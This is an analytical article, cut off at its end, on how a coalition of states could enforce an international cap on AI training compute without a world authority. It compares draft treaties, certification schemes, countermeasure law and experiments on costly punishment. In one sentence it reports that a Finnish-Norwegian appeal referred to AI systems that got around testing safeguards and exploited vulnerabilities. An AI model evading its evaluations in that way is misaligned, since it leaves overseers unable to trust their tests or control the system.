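# Collective enforcement of AI agreements without a central authority

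## Who enforces an AI agreement when no authority stands above states?

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would be a set of promises between governments about what they will let developers build. Most proposals focus on compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, which comes mostly from specialized chips. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed the proposals published since 2023 in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and found that most would regulate any model whose training takes more than a set number of floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. The suggested thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. Training compute is a rough proxy for danger because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. The chip supply chain is also so concentrated that sellers can count the chips and refuse to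 supply a buyer.

Inside a country, a developer who ignored such a threshold would face regulators, courts and eventually the police, but governments have no equivalent authority above them. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and it has no officers to enforce its judgments. The United Nations Security Council comes closest to a world executive, since it can order every member state to impose sanctions. But the United States and China each hold a veto, so the Council cannot act against either of the two countries that lead AI development. That leaves decentralized enforcement, in which the parties punish violations themselves.

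Suppose that twenty states agree to cap the compute that anyone under their jurisdiction may use to train one AI model, and one of them then trains a model well above the cap. Inspectors have counted its chips, its records cannot account for the hours those chips ran, and none of the other nineteen governments seriously doubts what happened. Any penalty now has to come from those nineteen. A sanction is a cost that states impose on another state, or a benefit they withhold from it, because it broke a rule. The states that impose the sanction are the senders, and the state they impose it on is the target. A coalition is a group of states that jointly impose a sanction, with no body above them that can compel any of them to take part.

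### From a finding to a penalty

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines in detail the separate problem of how the nineteen would catch the violator. It describes inspectors who count chips and put cameras in data centers, chips that report their own location, and bookkeeping by which a data center shows that it has too few unexplained chip-hours left for a forbidden training run. The paper leaves enforcement outside its scope, along with benefit sharing and scientific collaboration. It also assumes substantial political will for cooperation from the start. That assumption may not hold for enforcement, because a government may find it much easier to sign an agreement and admit inspectors than to stop selling to a big customer.

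In domestic law, when someone breaks a rule, further rules set out what officials can do about it. *Outcasting* (Hathaway and Shapiro, 2011) calls this an "enforcement chain". One rule forbids parking in front of a fire hydrant, the next orders the driver to pay a ticket, and a further one lets officials impound the car if the driver does not pay. The agreement among the twenty states may have only the first link of such a chain. If inspectors prove that one state has broken the agreement, the other nineteen have a grievance, but none of them has a duty to act unless the treaty provides for it.

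Each party also has reasons not to punish a violator. A government that stops chip exports loses sales for its own firms and may invite retaliation, while every party benefits if the violator returns to the cap. The temptation to leave punishment to others is called the second-order free-rider problem. Governments that agree on the facts can also disagree about how to respond, since one may see deliberate cheating where another sees an ally whose help it needs on other issues.

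States that act against a violator have three main tools. Export controls would keep AI chips, the equipment for making them, or access to foreign AI models away from the target. Trade restrictions would apply to goods unrelated to AI, for instance through tariffs on the target's steel or a ban on its cars. Exclusion would shut the target out of groups that benefit their members, such as a joint research program or a body that sets technical standards. Export controls can slow the forbidden training directly, while trade restrictions and exclusion mostly work by making the target lose more than it gained from the violation.

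### Outcasting

None of these tools involves force, and skeptics have long criticized international law as a whole for lacking it. Hathaway and Shapiro quote the international lawyer Anthony D'Amato, who in 1985 described the skeptics' question as how anyone can enforce a rule against an entire nation, especially a superpower. Skeptics argue that if nobody can, the rule is not really law and will not change what states do.

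Hathaway and Shapiro answer that the skeptics have taken the modern state as their only model of law. On that model, rules count as law only if the legal system enforces them through its own officials and those officials can ultimately use physical force. The two scholars reject both requirements. A legal system can leave enforcement to outsiders, who can deny the rule-breaker "the benefits of social cooperation and membership" instead of using violence. Hathaway and Shapiro call this outcasting. In *Outcasting* (2011), a summary for the law blog Opinio Juris, they insisted that outcasting goes well beyond shaming or shunning.

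Much of their evidence is historical. Medieval Iceland had laws but no police and relied on private individuals to enforce them, while the Church enforced canon law through excommunication. Among modern regimes, they point to the World Trade Organization (WTO), the Universal Postal Union and the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. In the WTO, a state that wins a case can get permission to suspend trade benefits it owes the loser. The penalty is lost trade, and the winning state imposes it rather than the WTO.

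Hathaway and Shapiro try to explain why outcasting regimes differ in design. The regimes vary in whether they require members to exclude a violator or only permit it, whether a ruling must come first, and whether states that the breach did not harm may join in. Hathaway and Shapiro recommend making exclusion mandatory where it burdens those who impose it, and drawing penalties from another field where the regime produces a public benefit. An AI cap clearly falls in the second group, because the nineteen cannot withhold whatever safety it provides from the violator alone. Responding in kind to an oversized training run would mean more oversized runs, which would destroy the agreement the coalition set out to enforce. The nineteen therefore have to take away something else that the violator wants.

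That requirement is also the idea's greatest weakness. Hathaway and Shapiro concede that outcasting depends on cooperative benefits, favors powerful states over weak ones, and stops short of violence. A country that imports all its advanced chips has a great deal to lose from exclusion, while one that designs the chips, or has a home market large enough to sustain it, has less to lose and more means to retaliate. Exclusion also cannot switch off a data center that is already running. Hathaway and Shapiro established in 2011 that exclusion can be a form of law enforcement and can give states a reason to comply. Whether that reason outweighs the gains from a forbidden model is an empirical question, and the answer will differ from target to target.

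### The law of countermeasures

Senders have legal duties too, though some sanctions are plainly lawful. A government that has never promised to supply chips may stop supplying them. Lawyers call such unfriendly but lawful conduct retorsion, and it can include embargoes, the withdrawal of voluntary aid and cuts in diplomatic contact. Other measures need a legal justification because they would break a promise the sender has made to the target. Bans on exports or imports often fall into this group, since most states have made each other broad promises in trade agreements. The sender may then look for an exception in the trade agreement itself, such as one for national security. Or it may rely on the law of countermeasures, which permits a state to respond to another state's breach with acts that would otherwise be unlawful.

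The rules on countermeasures are in the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, adopted on August 3, 2001. The Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) reproduces the text. The articles are not a treaty, but international tribunals have repeatedly relied on them as evidence of customary law, the unwritten law that binds states generally. The Commission's commentary, *Countermeasures* (2001), explains each condition for countermeasures.

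A state may take countermeasures only to induce the target to stop its breach and repair the harm, and the Commission expressly rules out punishment. Once the target has complied, the measures must end. This is awkward for an AI cap because the training run may be over before anyone discovers it. States could still take countermeasures to obtain reparation, which might mean deleting the model. But if the violator deleted the model and repaired any other harm, the states imposing the chip ban could no longer defend it as a countermeasure if they kept it for another five years to deter future violators.

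The sender must also call on the target to comply, announce its decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate. Because a warned target might use the time to protect itself, for example by pulling its money out of the sender's banks, the Commission allows urgent steps before the announcement where the sender needs them to preserve its rights. It had temporary asset freezes in mind. A violator with a few weeks' warning could stockpile chips, so a coalition would probably argue that the same exception covers an immediate halt to shipments, though no tribunal has ruled on such a case.

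Countermeasures must be reversible as far as possible, so that normal relations can resume. A halt to chip shipments easily meets this requirement, since the shipments can restart. Permanently disabling chips that the target already owns would be much harder to defend. Countermeasures may not use force or violate fundamental human rights.

Proportionality is the condition most likely to cause argument. A countermeasure must be commensurate with the injury, taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights at stake. International Law Commission commentary uses two cases to show that comparing losses is not enough. In a 1978 dispute over air routes, the American response hurt French airlines rather more than the original French action had hurt Pan Am. The tribunal still upheld the response, partly because an important principle of aviation policy was involved. In 1997 the International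 Court of Justice considered Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube after Hungary wrongly abandoned a joint dam project. The court found the diversion disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common resource.

The injury from an oversized training run is hard to identify if the model has so far hurt nobody. The nineteen could cite the seriousness of the danger the cap guards against, and the Commission's test allows for that argument. The target would reply that a speculative harm cannot justify billions in lost trade. Senders may respond in a different field from the breach, but the Commission notes that measures in the same or a closely related field satisfy the test more readily. By that reasoning, a chip ban is easier to justify legally than a tariff on cars.

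The Commission left open whether states not injured by a breach may take countermeasures. It reviewed the practice up to 2001. The United States banned trade with Uganda in 1978 over genocide. In 1982, at the United Kingdom's request, the members of the European Community, Australia, Canada and New Zealand stopped imports from Argentina after it seized the Falkland Islands. In 1998 Britain first planned to give Yugoslavia the year's notice that an aviation treaty required before ending flights, but then banned them immediately, arguing that President Milosevic had forfeited the right to notice through his human rights record. But the practice was sparse and came from a limited number of states, and the Commission concluded that it showed no clearly recognized entitlement to take countermeasures. Article 54 therefore preserves the right of uninjured states to take "lawful measures" without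 settling whether these include countermeasures.

If one of twenty parties breaks an AI agreement, the other nineteen may all count as injured. Under article 42 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a breach injures every party if it radically changes the position of all the others with respect to keeping the agreement. Disarmament treaties are the standard example, and a cap on training compute looks much the same, since each party holds back on the understanding that the rest do. States outside the agreement cannot make this argument. A major chip producer that had never joined could refuse to sell to the violator if no treaty prevented it, but its right to break a trade agreement in order to enforce other states' cap would be doubtful. The drafters of an AI treaty could remove some of this uncertainty in advance, because any special rules the parties write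 for themselves override the Commission's.

### What there is to enforce in December 2026

States may take countermeasures only in response to a breach of a binding obligation. Ignoring a non-binding declaration is not such a breach, so other states can respond only with acts that were already lawful. As of early December 2026, no treaty limits the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Scholefield and colleagues observed in 2025 that many international initiatives rest on voluntary commitments or broadly defined principles, and this is still true. The Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention is a treaty, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not cap training.

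President Trump and six AI companies signed the most prominent commitment of the past year, the White House Accord, on September 29, 2026. It is not an agreement between states. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The companies also promised to work to keep their AI tools from breaking into other systems, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) points out that the accord creates no legally binding rules, although Trump called it "almost like a constitution". *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (Atlantic Council, 2026) argues that it will need binding enforcement or federal oversight behind it. The accord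 also contains no promises to other governments, so if one of the six companies broke its word, no foreign state would have a legal complaint against the United States.

Other governments have issued appeals and statements. On September 21 Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which refers to AI systems that had got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries had joined by its release (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026, in Finnish). Five days later Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety. He thought it too late to ask for a pause but not too late to build institutions that could set safeguards and standards (Garekar, *Singapore proposes a UN framework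 convention on AI safety*, 2026). At a leaders' meeting on October 28, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a trial scheme for reporting AI incidents across borders (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026).

In November, governments affirmed a "common responsibility" for building safe AI in the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). At the same time, governments, researchers and large AI companies pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents, according to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026). The *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026) followed three days later and covers subjects including compute, AI security and international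 governance. A later treaty could turn the pledges to test and warn into duties. For now, a government that let its developers skip the tests would risk embarrassment and perhaps the loss of some cooperation with its partners.

The United States and China have also held talks, most recently when Presidents Trump and Xi met in November 2026, but these have produced no treaty that limits what either country may develop. Rules that a coalition could enforce against a state for training too large a model exist so far only in draft treaties, most of them written by researchers and campaigners.

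## What do proposed AI agreements say should happen to a violator?

Three proposals deal directly with what should happen to a state that breaks the rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a complete draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization that wants governments to halt work on AI far more capable than people. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international organization certify how well each country regulates AI, and that certified countries refuse to import AI products from uncertified ones. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an alliance whose members would share the benefits of AI and keep advanced chips away from everyone else.

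The nineteen states in the earlier example would need to know who decides whether a violation has occurred, who bears the cost of responding, and whether anyone has a duty to take part.

| Proposal | Who decides | Penalty | Who bears the cost | Duty to take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | The United States and China, by consensus; any party may also act on its own evidence | More monitoring, loss of AI hardware, sanctions | The states that impose the sanctions | None, except for limits on chip sales |
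| Certification, basic version | An international AI organization | Loss of certification, then trade restrictions | Firms and consumers in the states that restrict trade | None; each state chooses |
| Certification, strong version | An international AI organization | Loss of certification, then trade restrictions | Firms and consumers in all certified states | Yes, as a condition of each state's own certificate |
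| Chips for Peace | Not settled | Expulsion, then loss of chips and AI models | Members, with the biggest winners from AI also funding shared benefits | A commitment to keep high-risk AI from non-members |

### The MIRI draft treaty

The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data center. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips in a declared and monitored facility. The United States and China would lead the coalition and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council. Below the council, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips and coordinate inspections.

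Under Article XI, a party that suspects a breach would notify the accused state, the council and the head of the technical body. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain itself. Scher and colleagues borrowed this procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows up to ten days, and shortened it because AI advances quickly. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the complainant can ask the council to adjudicate. The council may then tell the technical body to collect documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. Article XI sets no deadline for the council's ruling.

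Even five days is long compared with a training run. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. If the work divided perfectly among more chips, 10,000 H100s would finish it in little more than a day. They concede that a country that kept its chips might break out of the agreement before others could stop it, though they are optimistic that strong verification and the political will to enforce would be enough. Sanctions that had to wait for a ruling might deter a run just over the cap, but they would probably come too late to interrupt it.

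Once the council has found a violation, it can require extra monitoring, restrict the violator's AI activities, order the violator to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend that parties take stronger measures under Article XII. The council has no customs service or banks, so a call for sanctions has no effect until governments act on it, and Article XI does not oblige them to. A government willing to break the cap may also ignore an order to hand over chips.

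Article XI contains no voting rule for deciding whether a violation occurred. The nearest rule, in Article III, requires consensus for all "proactive" council decisions but does not define the word. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the council as governing by unanimous consensus, so a finding almost certainly needs both American and Chinese agreement. Challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites, also expressly require the council's consensus. Articles III, X and XI do not require an accused council member to stand aside. If China accused the United States of an oversized run, the American representative could therefore block the inspection, the finding and the call for sanctions, even if nobody doubted the facts. Either government could do the same for an ally.

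Another version of the text, apparently an earlier one, gives the two powers much less control. That version, If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has a fifteen-member council made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. A simple majority can approve a challenge inspection and take most other decisions, and a conference in which every party has one vote considers compliance. Neither the United States nor China could block a ruling alone. In an August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) had likewise described an international body that would monitor AI development and enforce the ban on large training runs.

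In the November 2025 draft, the technical body does much of the monitoring and governments enforce the agreement. Scher and colleagues justify the smaller council by arguing that power over the agreement should match geopolitical realities and that a small council can adapt the rules faster. The change probably makes it easier for the United States and China to sign, but it also means the council cannot rule against either country without that country's consent.

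Article XII partly makes up for this by letting a party respond on its own judgment, without a council ruling, if it has credible evidence that any state is developing superintelligence or is about to. Except in emergencies, the party should begin with measures such as trade restrictions, economic sanctions, restrictions on assets, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. The draft allows any party to use force as a last resort, subject to conditions and to the council's review afterwards. Article II also makes the evidence easier to assemble by presuming that unauthorized training above the limits aims at superintelligence, so the party would have to show that the training took place but not prove the intention behind it.

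The United States and China would therefore each watch the other and decide for itself how to respond to a violation. Scher and colleagues intend this. They expect the two countries to verify and enforce compliance in parallel, and the technical body must share everything it learns with both. This could deter both countries from violating the agreement, since each has a great deal of trade to withdraw. But the other members of the coalition would have very little to do except follow one side or the other.

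Article XII leaves the legal position of economic sanctions unclear. It authorizes the drastic measures but mentions trade restrictions only as steps that should come before them. The parties promise not to retaliate against drastic measures that meet the article's conditions, but this promise does not on its face protect a party that has only restricted trade. A government that broke a trade agreement to punish a violator might still have to rely on the exceptions in that agreement or on the law of countermeasures. MIRI nonetheless lists trade and asset restrictions among the actions that the article authorizes, so negotiators may be able to fix the problem by changing the wording.

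No party has to impose these sanctions. Under Article I, each party must assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures that other parties take against superintelligence development in states outside the agreement. This duty does not cover measures against a member that cheats. Articles XI and XII also do not compensate a party for the trade it loses by imposing sanctions. The council's members fund the coalition's regular budget, but an exporter such as South Korea could lose a lot of business through a penalty that the United States and China called for.

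The rules on chips are stronger. Under Article VI, parties need the technical body's authorization to sell AI chips. The body would normally approve sales to other parties and refuse sales to outsiders. If it refused to authorize shipments to a violator, every party would have to withhold them. That would be a collective sanction, although either council member could veto the refusal. Oddly, a state that cheated while staying in the agreement would keep its presumption of approval until the technical body acted, whereas a state that left would immediately face a presumption against sales.

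A violator that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice under Article XV. During that time it would have to send its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment abroad or permanently disable them, and it would remain subject to Article XII after leaving. Scher and colleagues admit that this would be hard to enforce. North Korea withdrew from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the UN sanctions that followed did not stop its weapons program. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments worried about withdrawal could go further than the draft, for instance by letting American and Chinese officials install switches in chip clusters that would let each country permanently shut off the other's. Neither country would then need to persuade third states to join a boycott, though it is hard to imagine either military accepting the switches.

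Critics of the plan object that countries outside the agreement could keep developing AI and overtake those inside. MIRI replies that a coalition controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could deter and detect such projects without worldwide membership. This is fairly convincing for most potential holdouts but much less so for the United States, because a coalition without it would lose the company that designs most of the world's AI chips.

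By May 2026, MIRI had kept the council of two and the enforcement articles but was presenting the treaty as the last step in a gradual process. The two governments might start with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials and tell each other about major training runs in advance. Binding limits would follow only once the governments had tested ways to verify them.

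### Jurisdictional certification

Trager and colleagues modeled their plan partly on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well governments oversee their airlines and publishes the results. It cannot ground planes itself, but national regulators act on the results. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country's oversight falls short of the international standards, it can ban that country's airlines from flying to the United States. China and the European Union have related policies. A government that wants its airlines to serve the largest markets therefore has good reason to meet the standards.

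In the AI version, an International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies. It would check whether a government had adopted the agreed rules and whether its regulators could enforce them. The rules might include requiring a license for any model trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. Certified states would refuse imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting chips and AI models to those countries. A government that let its developers ignore the rules would lose its certificate. Its firms would then lose access to the certified markets, provided customs officials could trace AI in traded goods.

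In the basic version of the plan, each state chooses whether to restrict trade with countries that lack a certificate, roughly as in aviation. The weakness is that a government that found the restrictions too expensive could keep trading with the violator without losing its own certificate. In the strong version, after some lead time, the organization certifies only states that have written the restrictions into their own law.

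Suppose the twenty states have adopted the strong version and the organization withdraws the violator's certificate. The laws of the other nineteen already require them to close their markets to it, so no government has to propose a new sanction and defend it at home. If one of the nineteen then repeals its law to protect an important supplier, it no longer qualifies for its own certificate, and the remaining eighteen have to restrict trade with it too. Trager and colleagues point out that this reverses the usual collective action problem, because states would have to organize themselves to avoid punishing a violator rather than to punish one.

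This depends on the organization being willing to withdraw a certificate from an important country. Trager and colleagues have not settled who would govern it. It could be a UN agency, an independent nonprofit or a partnership between governments and private bodies. They suggest that the states with the most advanced AI industries might have a greater say, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency reserves board seats for countries advanced in nuclear technology. But they warn that the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation or nuclear power. Even if the United States and China had no veto, other board members would know that a vote against either would oblige their own governments to close off a huge market.

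The strong version is also harder to establish, because governments must commit themselves to sanctions before they know which countries will face them. Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of a key market might also set off a cascade that reduced the agreement to the basic version or destroyed it. A law against importing AI products from a small country would cost most members little. If the United States left, the same law would cut members off from many of the AI products their firms use every day, giving them a strong shared reason to repeal it. Automatic punishment is therefore most dependable against countries whose trade the other members don't need.

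Another gap is that Trager and colleagues cover only civilian AI, excluding systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. They expected military limits to take longer to negotiate and thought civilian rules could prepare the way. In the meantime, a government could keep its certificate while its own army trained a model far above the limit for private companies.

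Trager and colleagues think world trade law would permit the restrictions. Its exceptions cover measures that protect life, health or essential security interests, and restrictions based on an international standard are easier to defend against a charge of protectionism. A WTO panel might still apply a necessity test, weighing the importance of the goal, how much the ban contributes to it, how far the ban restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. The importance of preventing a catastrophe should be easy to establish, but the ban's contribution would be harder to show if officials could not tell which products contained AI from the violator.

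Trager and colleagues cite the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and lists countries that fall short, as evidence that similar regimes work. By their figures, 76 percent of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012. That is a large change in governments' laws and practices, but Trager and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to measure whether money laundering itself declined.

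Later accounts of the plan change the details slightly. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* (Trager, Kreps and Harack) made the import ban one of the standards a country would have to meet, and treated a ban on exporting chips as a possible addition. For imports, this is equivalent to the strong version. *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) again presented both versions, now labeled "Basic" and "Strong".

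### Chips for Peace

Members of O'Keefe's proposed alliance would commit to regulating the most capable AI at home, sharing its benefits widely, and jointly preventing non-members from undermining the arrangement. They would restrain non-members mainly through export controls, which might cover chips, large amounts of cloud computing, and the weights of dangerous models (the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone who has them can copy). O'Keefe compares the early alliance to CoCom, the committee through which Western countries coordinated their controls on exports to the communist bloc during the Cold War.

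In O'Keefe's proposal, the United States and its democratic allies would form the core of the agreement, since they contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain. A central organization would issue standards, and members would put them into domestic law. O'Keefe relies on expert inspections, reviews by other members, and the intelligence, law enforcement and diplomacy of the most influential states to catch members that fall short. A state that still failed to comply would risk expulsion and, with it, the loss of access to frontier AI hardware and software.

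O'Keefe does not explain who would vote on an expulsion or how large a majority it would need. This matters because members promise to withhold chips and help keep high-risk AI only from non-members, so they could keep supplying a violator until the alliance expelled it. A government that wanted to protect a valuable customer could oppose the expulsion without breaking its promise.

The alliance could also punish a violator by withdrawing shared benefits. The countries that gain most from AI would fund these benefits for the others, which could include subsidized access to models, dedicated computing capacity, help building local expertise, or cash. A poor member that buys few advanced chips might care more about losing this support than about an export ban. However, O'Keefe warns that a member could accept chips or model weights and then defect with them. Access to a model that runs in another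 member's data center is safer to offer, because the host can switch it off.

The wealthier members would thus have to fund the benefits and give up sales to states outside the alliance. O'Keefe notes that multilateral arms control has persistently struggled to get funding and that nobody can count on governments to be more generous this time. The plan also works best if private companies do most of the development and governments regulate them in good faith. O'Keefe acknowledges that a government may instead be lenient toward a national champion, or build advanced systems itself if it thinks its security depends on them.

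Both problems are most serious for the United States. O'Keefe wants procedures that would restrain the most powerful members from acting alone, but describes no penalty other than expulsion that the allies could use against the United States. If they expelled it, they would lose Nvidia's chips, the biggest cloud providers and most of the leading AI models. They would keep some important leverage, since Taiwan has the world's most advanced chip factories and the Netherlands has the only maker of the machines those factories need for the finest circuits, but they would have to be willing to use it against the country whose membership gives the alliance most of its value.

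O'Keefe left open whether to admit China, which was already trying to build its own chip industry, and expected success in that effort to seriously weaken an alliance that excluded it. A later proposal by Scher and colleagues, who cite CoCom as a precedent for their chip controls, gives China a seat on the governing council from the start. Other writers have proposed a coalition of middle powers that could act without the United States or China. If China could make enough advanced chips for itself, admitting it would close the largest gap in the export controls, but expelling it for breaking the rules would deprive it of very little.

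## Why would a state pay to punish someone else's violation?

Neither the MIRI draft nor the basic version of certification requires governments to help punish a violator. Each government would compare the cost of imposing sanctions with what its own participation would achieve, and most would find that taking part isn't worth the cost.

The difficulty of getting states to punish each other's violations is called the second-order free-rider problem. A state that secretly trains a model above the agreed cap is an ordinary free rider, because it benefits from the others' restraint without restraining itself. A state that respects the cap but keeps selling chips to the violator is a second-order free rider, because it benefits from the sanctions without sharing their cost.

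Some invented numbers show how strongly a state is tempted to leave sanctions to others. Suppose each of the other nineteen states loses 10 units of security and income from the violation. A state that imposes sanctions loses 3 units in trade and lowers the chance that the violation continues by five percentage points.

A government that imposes sanctions spends 3 units to reduce its own expected loss by 0.5 units (5 percent of 10). Acting leaves it 2.5 units worse off, however many others act, so if each government considers only its own interests, none acts and all nineteen lose the full 10 units. If all nineteen imposed sanctions, the chance of the violation continuing would fall by 95 percentage points. Each state would save an expected 9.5 units at a cost of 3, leaving it 6.5 units better off.

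| States imposing sanctions | Chance that the violation continues | Net gain for each sender | Gain for each state that stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | −2.5 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 65% | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 15 | 25% | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| 19 | 5% | 6.5 | none stay out |

A few governments might act anyway. A neighbor that stood to lose more than 60 units would find sanctions worthwhile on its own, since 5 percent of 60 is 3. A government would also find them worthwhile if they cost it almost nothing, perhaps because its steelmakers had wanted a tariff on the violator for years. Governments also do better when they decide as a bloc, because each can count on the others to act. If seven states acted together, each would pay 3 units and gain 3.5.

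### When sanctions need fifteen states

Sanctions may not get steadily stronger as more states join. Five chip suppliers achieve little by refusing to sell if a sixth fills the orders. Suppose instead that the violation ends if at least fifteen of the nineteen states take part, and continues otherwise.

Two outcomes are now stable, meaning that no government could do better by changing only its own decision. In one, nobody imposes sanctions, because a lone sender would lose 3 units and gain nothing. In the other, exactly fifteen states impose them. Each of the fifteen gains 7 units on balance, and any that pulled out would lose 10 units to save 3. The other four gain the full 10 without imposing sanctions, and they have no reason to join because a sixteenth sender would add nothing.

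That is an improvement, because a coalition of fifteen can hold together once it exists. But there are 3,876 ways to choose the four governments that stay out, and every government wants to be one of the four. Game theorists call this a game of chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) found the same game in the decision to join a treaty. If countries in Barrett's model decide one after another, the first stay out and the last have to join.

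Governments would therefore hurry to commit themselves to staying out of the sanctions, for instance by signing long supply contracts with the violator. If five succeeded, the sanctions would fail and all nineteen would lose 10 units. Negotiators could add a clause that delays sanctions until fifteen states have signed up. Nobody would then pay for failed sanctions, though governments would still quarrel over who had to sign.

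Now suppose that any state refusing to impose sanctions loses benefits worth 4 units, such as its place in a joint research program. A state loses at most 3 units by imposing sanctions, so every state imposes them, with or without a threshold. This works only if other states withhold the benefits. If expelling a state from the research program also hurts the remaining members, each of them would rather overlook the refusal or let others deal with it.

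### Punishment in the laboratory

Economists study this problem using public goods games, which volunteers play for real money. Each player receives some money and decides how much of it to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among the players, so the group earns the most if everyone contributes, but each player earns the most by keeping their money. In many versions, players can then pay to reduce one another's earnings. Someone who cared only about money and would never meet the others again would not pay to do this.

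In a 1986 experiment, the psychologist Toshio Yamagishi let subjects choose whether to pay for an institution that would impose sanctions (described in Ramalingam et al., 2014, *An individualistic approach to institution formation*). Anyone could leave the others to pay, so the subjects faced a second free-rider problem on top of the original one.

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (1999, final version 2000), Fehr and Gächter let players punish each other directly. They put 112 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens a round. Each token contributed to the pot paid every member 0.4 tokens. After seeing what the others had contributed, players could assign each other punishment points, and each point removed a tenth of the target's earnings for that round. One point cost the punisher 1 token and ten points cost 30. Some groups stayed together for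 ten rounds. In other sessions the computer reshuffled the players every round, so a punisher had almost no chance of benefiting if the target behaved better later.

The students punished anyway. In the reshuffled groups, average contributions were 3.7 tokens without punishment and 11.5 with it. In the stable groups, they were 7.5 and 17.0, and 82.5 percent of players contributed everything they had in the last round with punishment. Players in the stable groups who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received a mean of 6.8 punishment points, which cost them about two-thirds of their earnings. Fehr and Gächter attribute the punishment to anger at free riders. Elinor Ostrom and two colleagues had already tested costly punishment in 1992, but in groups whose members could expect to profit from it later.

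In 2002 Fehr and Gächter published a stricter test, in which no two players met twice. Participants played six rounds without punishment, then six with it. Contributions again fell without punishment and rose with it. But Sigmund points out in his 2007 review, *Punish or perish?*, that players usually earned less on average in the rounds with punishment, because fines and the cost of imposing them used up the gains. Punishment benefits a group only later, when the threat alone keeps people contributing.

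The players in these experiments could not easily take revenge, because nobody learned who had punished them. Fehr and Gächter's software also reordered its list of the other players so that nobody could follow an individual from round to round. Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, let players punish those who had punished them. Cooperators became less willing to punish, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups that could not punish. According to a 2004 draft, *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, contributions declined at about the same rate as in the game without punishment, in both stable and reshuffled groups.

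A state that stopped selling chips to a great power would expect retaliation, so this result is more relevant to AI agreements than the original one. But governments can also talk to each other. In a similar game, Andrighetto et al. found that players who could communicate contributed and earned more, whether or not they could retaliate. A coalition that agreed in advance on what counts as a fair penalty might avoid some of the feuding.

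Some players also punish those who have contributed most. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same experiment with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. The groups again had four members with 20 tokens each, and a punisher could pay 1 token to take 3 from someone else. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 5.7 tokens in Athens to 18.0 in Boston. The option to punish raised contributions in 11 cities and made no significant difference in the other five.

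Punishment of cooperators explains much of the gap. Contributions were lower in cities where players punished cooperators more, with a rank correlation of −0.90 across the 16 cities. Revenge was one likely motive, since players punished in one round tended to punish cooperators more in the next. Players also punished cooperators more in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms against acts such as tax evasion and fare dodging. But the 2024 paper *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* warns that correlations between cities cannot show what caused what.

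Whether punishment helps also depends on the kind of public good. *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas* (Fatas and Mateu, 2015) reports experiments in southern Europe, where earlier studies had found a lot of antisocial punishment. It again undermined cooperation in the standard game. But when the lowest contribution determined what the whole group received, punishment substantially raised contributions and players needed less of it. A cap on AI training partly resembles this second game, since one reckless state could undo the restraint of all the others.

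### Making refusal expensive

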